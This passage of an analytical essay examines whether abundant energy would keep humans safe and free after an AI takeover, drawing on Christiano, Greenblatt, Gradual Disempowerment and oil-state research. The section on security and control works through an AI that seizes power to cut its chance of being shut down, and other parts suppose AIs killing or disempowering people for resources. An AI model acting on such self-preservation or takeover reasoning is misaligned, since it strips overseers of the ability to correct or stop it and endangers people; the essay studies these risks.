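Soares mentions other galaxies because the expansion of the universe is carrying them out of reach. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) calculates that something leaving today at the speed of light could eventually reach places that are now up to 16.6 billion light-years away. The paper treats this distance as a travel budget, which waiting uses up at the speed of light. A year's delay therefore shortens the radius by one light-year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of reachable space lost is three times as large:

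3 ÷ (16.6 × 10⁹) = 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year

Matter is spread fairly evenly on this scale, so the AI would lose about the same share of the matter within reach. With slower probes, it would lose the same share of a smaller total. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, so a year's delay would put around 360 billion stars out of reach, or 11,000 for each second.

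| Delay | Share of reachable matter lost | Stars lost | Share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 billion | 8 cents |
| One month | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 30 billion | $2.60 |
| One year | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 360 billion | $31 |
| Five years | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.8 trillion | $154 |

Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's output. An AI that wants everything it can reach would lose more by waiting a trillionth of a second than by leaving Earth that light.

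Leaving a gap in the swarm would hardly slow the AI down. The delay would come mainly from building up its industry without ruining Earth's climate. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guesses in a comment replying to Soares that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by more like a month than a year. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt similarly thinks that keeping people alive would probably slow the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year.

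These estimates could be too low. If stripping Earth let the AI start work on Mercury with 1,000 times as much equipment, or about ten doublings, it would finish the swarm about five years sooner. But even with a five-year delay, the AI would lose less than a billionth of the matter within its reach.

### The argument from slight care

Christiano and Greenblatt argue that an AI would accept so small a loss if it cared about people even very slightly. Christiano writes that most human societies would devote far more than a trillionth of their resources to all sorts of goals. For the whole world, a trillionth comes to about $100 a year. People spend more than that on protecting the environment, on treating fictional characters well, and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

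He expects an AI's preferences to form in a similarly messy way. He knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI would not care at all about the civilisation that created it. He could see putting the chance that it would care at least a little as low as 50 percent, but not as low as 10 percent.

Someone else might also reward the AI for sparing people. It might meet aliens who care about humans, or take part in acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate each predict what the other would do and act accordingly. In Christiano's example, humans who survive elsewhere in the universe could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and reward the ones that behave kindly. A real AI could then never be certain that it wasn't in such a simulation.

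Even a very small chance of a reward could matter. A one-in-a-million chance of gaining an extra ten-thousandth of its resources would be worth 10⁻¹⁰ of them to the AI, more than six times what it would lose from a month's delay. But there is also a tiny chance that somebody might reward the AI for doing something with Earth that killed everyone. Soares says that one version of this reasoning, in which an AI cooperates with distant agents because they think as it does, has looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has tried to study it closely.

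Yudkowsky also replies that if Arnault handed out $77 at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more possible uses for $77 than that. Similarly, the small share of sunlight Earth needs doesn't alone explain why an AI would choose people out of everything it could use its resources for.

There is a fairly good explanation for why an AI might care about people in particular. Developers train AIs on human writing and reward them for helping human users, so people are far more prominent in an AI's training than a random cause. Greenblatt says this could also give an AI harmful wishes about people, but he considers that much less likely.

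Assuming that AIs have already seized power against their developers' intentions, Greenblatt roughly estimates an 85 percent chance that they would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that a slight motive would not be enough. That leaves about a 70 percent chance that people would survive the AIs' industrial expansion because of that motive.

His overall forecast is much grimmer, because AIs might also kill people to seize or keep power. He expects about half of all living people to die after such a takeover, and puts the chance of extinction at about 25 percent. A reader who accepted the structure of his argument put the chance that AIs would care even slightly at no more than 10 to 15 percent. None of these numbers comes from data or a model.

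### The exchange over Palisade Research's claim

The same disagreement came up over a claim by Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of AI. In *Bounty for Evidence on Some of Palisade Research's Beliefs*, benwr and Ladish (2024) offered at least $20 each for the best evidence for and the best evidence against each of 21 beliefs. One of these beliefs is that any sufficiently advanced set of agents "will monopolize all energy sources", including sunlight, fossil fuels and geothermal heat, and leave none for others.

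A commenter called Milan W made two objections. Even a superintelligence has opportunity costs, so the most efficient way for it to expand might bypass the energy people use, at least for a while, just as people don't fight ants for their resources. An AI might also care about people a little, as most people in rich countries want chimpanzees to survive in the wild. Milan W therefore expects people to survive and an AI to take almost everything except Earth.

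The first objection is mostly about timing, because the AI would still have to decide what to do about Earth once it had used the easier sources. It could also harm people without being hostile to them, as people harm ants when they build roads over anthills.

The second objection is stronger, because Palisade's claim would be false if all the most powerful agents held back even slightly. But chimpanzees are endangered, even though most people wish them well, because some people want the forests they live in.

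### How much care, and of what kind

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the argument from slight care in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that an AI would pick up a preference for "free people getting what they want" just because the idea appears in its training data. If it did, they expect its other preferences to distort that one. People who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might also want to change it.

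Even an undistorted preference could go wrong in many ways. The AI might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s. It might count all animals nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. They say the most likely outcome by far is still that an AI would use up Earth for its own ends and kill everyone in the process.

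An AI could avoid some of these outcomes by asking people what they wanted and leaving them alone if they objected, but it would have to give some weight to their answers as well as their survival. Greenblatt also thinks a very slight motive might not save the natural world. An AI might boil the oceans and keep people in shelters, or scan their brains and run them as software. He thinks running people as software might take only a trillionth of the AI's resources, while preserving Earth would take more, though probably still less than a billionth.

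The amount of care needed depends on how the AI weighs people against everything else. The reader who replied to Greenblatt imagined an AI that counts each human death as −1 and each star it controls as +1,000. Eight billion deaths would then be as bad as losing eight million stars, so this AI would give up Earth's sunlight, or even the whole Sun, to prevent them. But it would lose eight million stars for every 12 minutes of delay. It would accept a month's delay only if it valued each person's life at nearly four stars.

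Suppose instead that an AI set aside a fixed share of its resources for people, as some households do for charity. A share of one billionth would cover the losses from a delay of more than five years. This AI would therefore not kill everyone to save a month, as the previous AI would, although both care only slightly about people.

Impatience would also increase an AI's loss from leaving Earth its sunlight. If an AI valued resources 10 percent less for each year it had to wait for them, a month's delay would reduce their value to it by 0.9 percent, hundreds of millions of times the loss in the table. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would have less reason to attempt a slow takeover and more reason to accept a deal from people.

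Competition between AIs would have a similar effect. Suppose two AIs are building collectors around the Sun, each doubling its number every six months, and one pauses for a month to protect Earth. It will have 11 percent fewer collectors than its rival for as long as the growth lasts. When they have covered the Sun, it will hold 47 percent of the total instead of 50, which is 6 percent less than it would have had. An AI that would give up a billionth of its resources for people might not give up 6 percent unless its rival agreed to the same pause. Christiano thinks such conflict is the most likely reason for people to die after an AI takeover, because a delay of a few days barely changes the total the AIs get but can decide which of them gets it.

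## How people could be subordinated without any shortage

The fourth premise of the argument from abundant energy says that people would be safe and free if everyone had all the energy they could ever use. Whether they would be free depends partly on what freedom is, and the philosopher Philip Pettit's account is the hardest for this premise to satisfy. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit holds that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will and the other has no control over how it uses that power. It can do so without ever interfering. A slave with a kind master may go for years without an order or a blow, but does as he likes only because the master allows it.

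Pettit later took an example from Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald, a banker, adores his wife Nora and gives her nearly everything she wants, though he forbids her macaroons. Nineteenth-century law and custom would let him refuse her everything else too. Pettit considers Nora unfree, and a bigger household income would not change that.

Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that a power nobody is likely to use takes away very little freedom. On their view, people ruled by a reliably kind AI would be almost free, and how free they were would depend on how reliable its kindness was. Pettit thinks people also need a way to hold the AI accountable, such as votes, courts, strikes or the option of leaving. Advanced AI could weaken these even if energy cost nothing.

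### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose their influence without any AI planning to take it. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons: people deliberately control them, through actions such as voting and choosing what to buy, and these institutions can't run without human work, taxes and soldiers. They think the second reason may matter more, and that people underrate it because they have never seen a society without it.

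Soldiers can obstruct a seizure of power by refusing orders. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow the Soviet leadership, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Machines that obeyed every order would have removed that obstacle.

Taxes give people similar leverage over governments. Suppose a government gets 90 percent of its revenue from people's work and spending and 10 percent from AI companies. A general strike that halves what people pay would cost it 45 percent of its revenue. If the proportions were reversed, the same strike would cost it 5 percent, and the AI companies could threaten the government far more effectively than the strikers could.

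Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome "relative disempowerment". People might stay rich through investments or public payments while their share of the economy shrank. Suppose people direct 90 units of an economy and AI systems direct 10. The human part grows by 3 percent a year and the AI part doubles every year. After ten years, people have 121 units, a third more than they started with, but their share has fallen from 90 percent to about 1 percent. If political influence follows economic share, they have lost nearly all of that too.

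In the harsher outcome, AI outbids people for land and energy until people can't meet their basic needs. Abundant energy would make that less likely, but it would do little to prevent relative disempowerment. It could even speed up that disempowerment by letting the AI part of the economy grow faster.

People could use governments to protect their position, but Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to spend some of their growing wealth on changing laws and public opinion. Managers and officials who insist on keeping humans involved would lose out to rivals who don't. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its developers intend would not be enough, because a system could do that and still replace the people whose work gave them influence.

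The argument probably overstates how much political power depends on being useful. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet few democratic governments dare to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. But workers and soldiers also have a reason to protect pensions, since they expect to grow old themselves. No government has ever been able to do without its voters' work and military service, so nobody knows how long one that could would respect election results.

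In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. He points out that the feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' account always makes matters worse, whereas real societies notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. He expects the anticipation of advanced AI to provoke serious social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives.

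This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would go smoothly or that anyone can forecast its course, but a weaker reason to think that people would win. A strike works only while employers need the strikers, so people would have to resist early, when living standards may still be rising and the danger is easy to dismiss.

### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get much of their money without needing most of their people. Political scientists call them rentier states, because they live on rents from a resource, usually oil. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares them to states that could come to depend on AI. It argues that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money or can threaten their hold on power. A government that lives on oil has less reason to build schools, because educating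 people doesn't produce more oil. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would also have less reason to educate its citizens.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes brought in 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. Oil provides about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because AI doesn't run out and could replace the soldiers and officials that oil states still employ.

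Not all oil states neglect their people. Drago and Laine quote figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each country had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell from 263 to only 109. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI by the token, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but these figures show otherwise, at least for Oman.

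Oman tells us more about the fourth premise than Equatorial Guinea does. Sultan Qaboos gave his people hospitals and schools, but they had no way to remove him, and he ruled until he died in 2020. Omanis were much better supplied than Equatorial Guineans, but both populations were dominated in Pettit's sense.

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to a serious rebellion in Oman, which led its rulers to buy off their people with public services. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of rebellion would win such concessions from a government with advanced AI. They argue that the government could detect nearly every plot and defeat an uprising with cheap drones, and that a ruler who made concessions under threat could withdraw them once the threat had passed.

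### The evidence on oil and democracy

If the comparison is sound, governments with a lot of oil should answer less to their people. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this with data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, and found that oil and mineral wealth tended to make governments less democratic. Ross considered three explanations:

- Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spend generously, so people demand less of a say.
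- They can pay for larger security forces.
- Growth based on oil doesn't produce the educated, specialised workforce that tends to push for democracy.

All three could apply to AI, but the first is disputed even for oil. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that governments account for their spending.

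Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, came to the opposite conclusion, that more oil income did not make countries less democratic. Comparing oil states with other countries can mislead, because something in a country's history might have made it both undemocratic and dependent on oil. They therefore tracked each country over time, using data that went back to 1800 and covered up to 163 countries. In their main test, the effect of oil income on democracy was slightly positive. Only eight of the 53 resource-dependent countries they examined individually appeared to become less democratic as resource income rose.

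In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reran the analysis on the same data and found that the result depended on the period. The table shows the yearly chance that a country became democratic, by the value of the oil and gas it produced per person.

| Period | Under $100 of oil per person | Over $100 | Over $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–2002 | 1.23% | 1.58% | 1.22% |
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
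| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

At 1981–2002 rates, a country with little oil would have a 53 percent chance of becoming democratic within 20 years, compared with 27 percent for a country with over $100 of oil per person and 14 percent for one with over $500.

Andersen and Ross think the change came from a shift in who collected the money. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Then governments took over the industry. Andersen and Ross cite one study that puts the governments' share of the profits at 50 percent in the early 1960s and 98 percent by 1974. They acknowledge that they can't prove this shift was the cause.

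The effect looks much smaller when each country is compared with its own past. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the model assumes oil's effect changed in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it assumes 1984. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a date that nobody can determine exactly. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, find no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy and civil rights.

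*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries past their peak year of oil production. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers, and by about 13 in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell soon after the peak and pro-democracy protests increased, which fits the theory that rulers had been using oil money to hold off demands for democracy. Other events could explain the change, but they would have had to coincide with the peaks in many countries and in different years.

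There is fairly good evidence that oil money has helped autocrats stay in power since about 1980. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, calls this evidence robust. There is much less evidence that oil turns democracies into dictatorships. Andersen and Ross themselves cite studies that find no average effect on countries that are already democratic. Masi and Ricciuti, in *Oil discoveries and democracy*, find that the effect of oil discoveries varies between countries, and Drago and Laine cite their work as evidence that strong democracies escaped the harm. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, report that oil has not transformed Guyana's politics as the theory predicts.

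The record of oil states supports a narrower warning than the one in *The Intelligence Curse*. Revenue from AI would probably entrench governments that are already unaccountable, while established democracies might cope. But every oil state has needed human workers, officials and soldiers. An AI state might not, and the data don't show what a democracy would do in that case. If AI revenue never ran out, there would also be no recovery like the one that followed peak oil.

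### Conflict over security and control

An AI with all the energy it could use might still have a reason to disempower people, because they could switch it off. Suppose an AI's only goal is to keep running, and each year people have a 1 in 100 chance of shutting it down. It can expect to run for about 100 years. If it seized control, the yearly risk would fall to 1 in 10,000, and it could expect to run for about 10,000 years. If the attempt failed, people would shut it down at once. Given its goal, the attempt is worth making if the chance of success is above 100 ÷ 10,000, or 1 percent.

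Abundant energy wouldn't change the 1 percent threshold. If it made each year of running a thousand times more valuable to the AI, both sides of the comparison would grow a thousandfold.

Other changes would greatly raise the threshold. If people could convincingly promise to cut the risk of shutdown to one in 5,000 a year, the AI would need a 50 percent chance of success. If it valued each year 10 percent less than the year before, it would need a chance of over 90 percent. An AI that cared only about finishing this week's work would have almost nothing to gain. The danger from the off switch therefore depends on how patient the AI is and how much it trusts people.

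People face the same problem, because giving up the off switch would make the AI more secure and them less secure. They could also build a second AI to oppose the first, which Soares considers one reason an AI might strike early. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post on the forum LessWrong, places the greatest danger of conflict before AIs have an overwhelming advantage, when people can still threaten them.

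In Gans's model of an unstoppable AI, strength matters only as a means of taking resources. But two such agents would compete over strength itself, which is relative, so doubling the energy of both would leave each as strong compared with the other as before.

Control over a shared decision also stays scarce however rich everyone is. If engineers could set Earth's temperature by reflecting sunlight, people in Canada and people in India might want different settings, and AI systems might prefer a colder planet than either group because their computers would be cheaper to cool. But Earth can have only one average temperature. More energy would make every option affordable, but it wouldn't determine who got to choose. The economist Fred Hirsch made a related point in 1976 about "positional goods", such as the top job in a company, which economic growth can't provide for everyone.

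Abundance might even intensify some rivalries. *Natural reward as the fundamental macroevolutionary force* (Gilbert, 2019) starts from the same observation as the argument from abundant energy, that life on Earth uses hardly any of the Sun's output. Gilbert, an evolutionary biologist, infers that living things take part in a "struggle for supremacy" as well as Darwin's struggle for existence. Competitors fight over what is already in use when a resource is scarce, but when a great deal of energy is untapped, they race to exploit it first, and the winner gets a temporary monopoly.

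Gilbert's paper proposes a theory about the history of life but does not test it. Simple arithmetic, though, shows how the same thing could happen with machines. Suppose two groups of machines each double every year and one starts three years earlier. If there is room for only 1,000 machines on each side, the late starter catches up within three years of the leader filling its space. The leader stays eight times as large for as long as both groups have room to keep doubling. That could be harmless, since the smaller group is growing too, but it becomes dangerous if the larger group also has eight times the weapons.

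### A peaceful division that leaves people dependent

*The Limits to AIs* presents a forecast that its author, Ugo Bardi, means to be hopeful. Most AIs leave for space, people keep the cooler parts of a mined-out Earth, and nobody attacks anyone. But Bardi doubts that people could maintain today's technology on recycled metal, and he thinks they might return to a purely agricultural society. The human population shrinks, as he thinks it would anyway, and people never settle in space.

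These people are short of minerals, but they have enough sunlight, wind and geothermal heat to live on. They build things, fall in love and quarrel, much as people do now. They might trade with the AIs, which could use living cells to make some organic compounds. Bardi thinks this would give the AIs a reason to stabilise Earth's climate, which he expects them to do better than people could.

Each of these comforts depends on a decision people can't influence. If the AIs stopped needing organic compounds, they could let the climate deteriorate. If they wanted Canada for solar panels after all, farmers with recycled tools couldn't stop them. Bardi writes that humans would have no chance in a fight against robots. He ends by appealing to mercy, citing Shakespeare, the Koran and the novelist Ursula Le Guin, and says he thinks AIs will be merciful, though he calls this part highly speculative.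 If he is right, people are safe because the AIs are kind, and the abundance of sunlight in space only means the AIs give up little by being kind.

Minerals from the asteroids could restore people's technology and still leave them dependent on the AIs. People would stop being dependent only if they kept enough industry, weapons or bargaining power to deter the AIs.

### Whether comfort would be enough

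Many people might happily accept such an arrangement. Drago and Laine cite World Bank figures showing that about 73.5 percent of people in the Democratic Republic of Congo lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Many people also live under governments they can't vote out. Someone who is already poor and powerless would give up little in exchange for wealth, and under Pettit's theory, freedom from domination doesn't necessarily outweigh food, medicine and a long life.

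*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues more fully that people would live comfortably. People mistreat farm animals because they want meat, and conquerors mistreated populations whose labour they wanted. A superintelligent AI would have no use for people, so it would have no reason to make their lives worse. If it cared about them even slightly, it could run their society as well as physics allows with whatever resources it gave them. The post also argues that people could live in a world an AI had arranged without living under its orders, just as they already live within the laws of physics without feeling coerced.

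The comparison with physics is weak because an AI's values could change, while the laws of physics don't. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that the AI, or whatever succeeds it, stops caring about people. The chance that people's comfort lasts 1,000 years is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The post assumes that AIs would be competent enough to keep their values from ever drifting. If so, the yearly chance might be close to zero, but people would have no way to check this or to correct a mistake.

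The post's author concedes in the comments that even slight care might not protect anyone now alive. An AI in a hurry could let everyone die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. It would have preserved humanity by its own standards, and nobody could have objected in time. Another commenter calls the arrangement fragile, because AIs that valued people a little less would let them die out, and AIs that valued them a little more would share power.

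The post also describes permanent disempowerment as a real loss. People would get a tiny part of the matter within reach, which would limit how far they could develop and, in the very distant future, how long they could last. Whether that matters depends partly on values. Someone who cares only about the comfort of people alive today could reasonably accept this arrangement if the risk of the AI later changing its mind was low enough. For someone who agrees with Pettit, no level of comfort makes up for having no say, though comfort without a say might still be better than poverty without one.

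### Legal rights for AIs

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, want to make peace worthwhile for both people and AIs before either can win easily. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they argue that people and AIs with conflicting goals would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. They think laws against cruelty to AIs would do little to prevent conflict, because such laws would give neither side anything to lose by fighting.

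A made-up example shows how trade could change the choice of whether to attack. Suppose people and AIs each hold 50 units of wealth, and a war would destroy 20 of the 100 and leave the winner with the other 80. A side that strikes first wins three times out of four, and if both strike at once, each has an even chance. The table shows what one side can expect.

| What one side does | If the other keeps the peace | If the other strikes |
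|---|---|---|
| Keeps the peace without trade | 50 | 20 |
| Keeps the peace and trades | 70 | 20 |
| Strikes | 60 | 40 |

Without trade, each side does better by striking, whatever the other side does. If trade adds 20 units to each side, a side that expects peace does better by keeping it. But a side that expects an attack still does better by striking first, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it. Salib and Goldstein favour many small deals spread over a long period, which would build trust and mean that a side that cheated lost future business.

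The proposal depends on two conditions that advanced AI could undermine. First, people need to have something worth buying. If their contribution to trade shrank until peace was worth only 52 units to the AIs, the AIs would again prefer to strike. Falling wages would be a sign that people's contribution was shrinking. Second, people need to be able to resist an attack. If the AIs would win 95 percent of the time by striking first, they could expect 76 units from war and only 70 from trade.

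Property rights for AIs could also speed up gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues warn that some AI systems may effectively own themselves. An AI that could own factories and keep its profits might legally and peacefully end up owning almost everything. Salib and Goldstein's proposal looks most useful in the early period, when AIs are strong enough to do harm but people can still defend themselves and have work that AIs would pay for. It could give people time to find a more lasting arrangement.

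### Institutions that outlast people's usefulness

Norway shows that a government with a lot of oil can still answer to its people. In Ross's 2001 ranking of countries by their reliance on oil exports, Norway came between Syria and Iran. Its national fund now holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each resident. Drago and Laine credit good government. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials and a free press when it found oil.

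If the order of events saved Norway, countries should strengthen their institutions before AI makes people unnecessary. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress accelerates sharply. It suggests spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries so that no single group controls them all. *Position* likewise urges governments to tax AI while they still have a reason to care what voters want.

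Norway is an incomplete test because its government still depends on its people. About 70 percent of government revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians staff the ministries, courts and army, so they could bring the state to a halt if the government ignored them.

Without that leverage, an institution would last only if someone or something enforced its rules on the powerful. Today, people do this by refusing unlawful orders, leaking documents and going on strike. If AI systems ran the ministries and the army, they would have to refuse unlawful orders themselves, even from the officials or companies in charge of them. Citizens would need a way to verify that the systems would refuse, and no single group could be allowed to retrain them in secret. If court rulings were carried out only when the machines' owners agreed, people's legal rights would not protect them.
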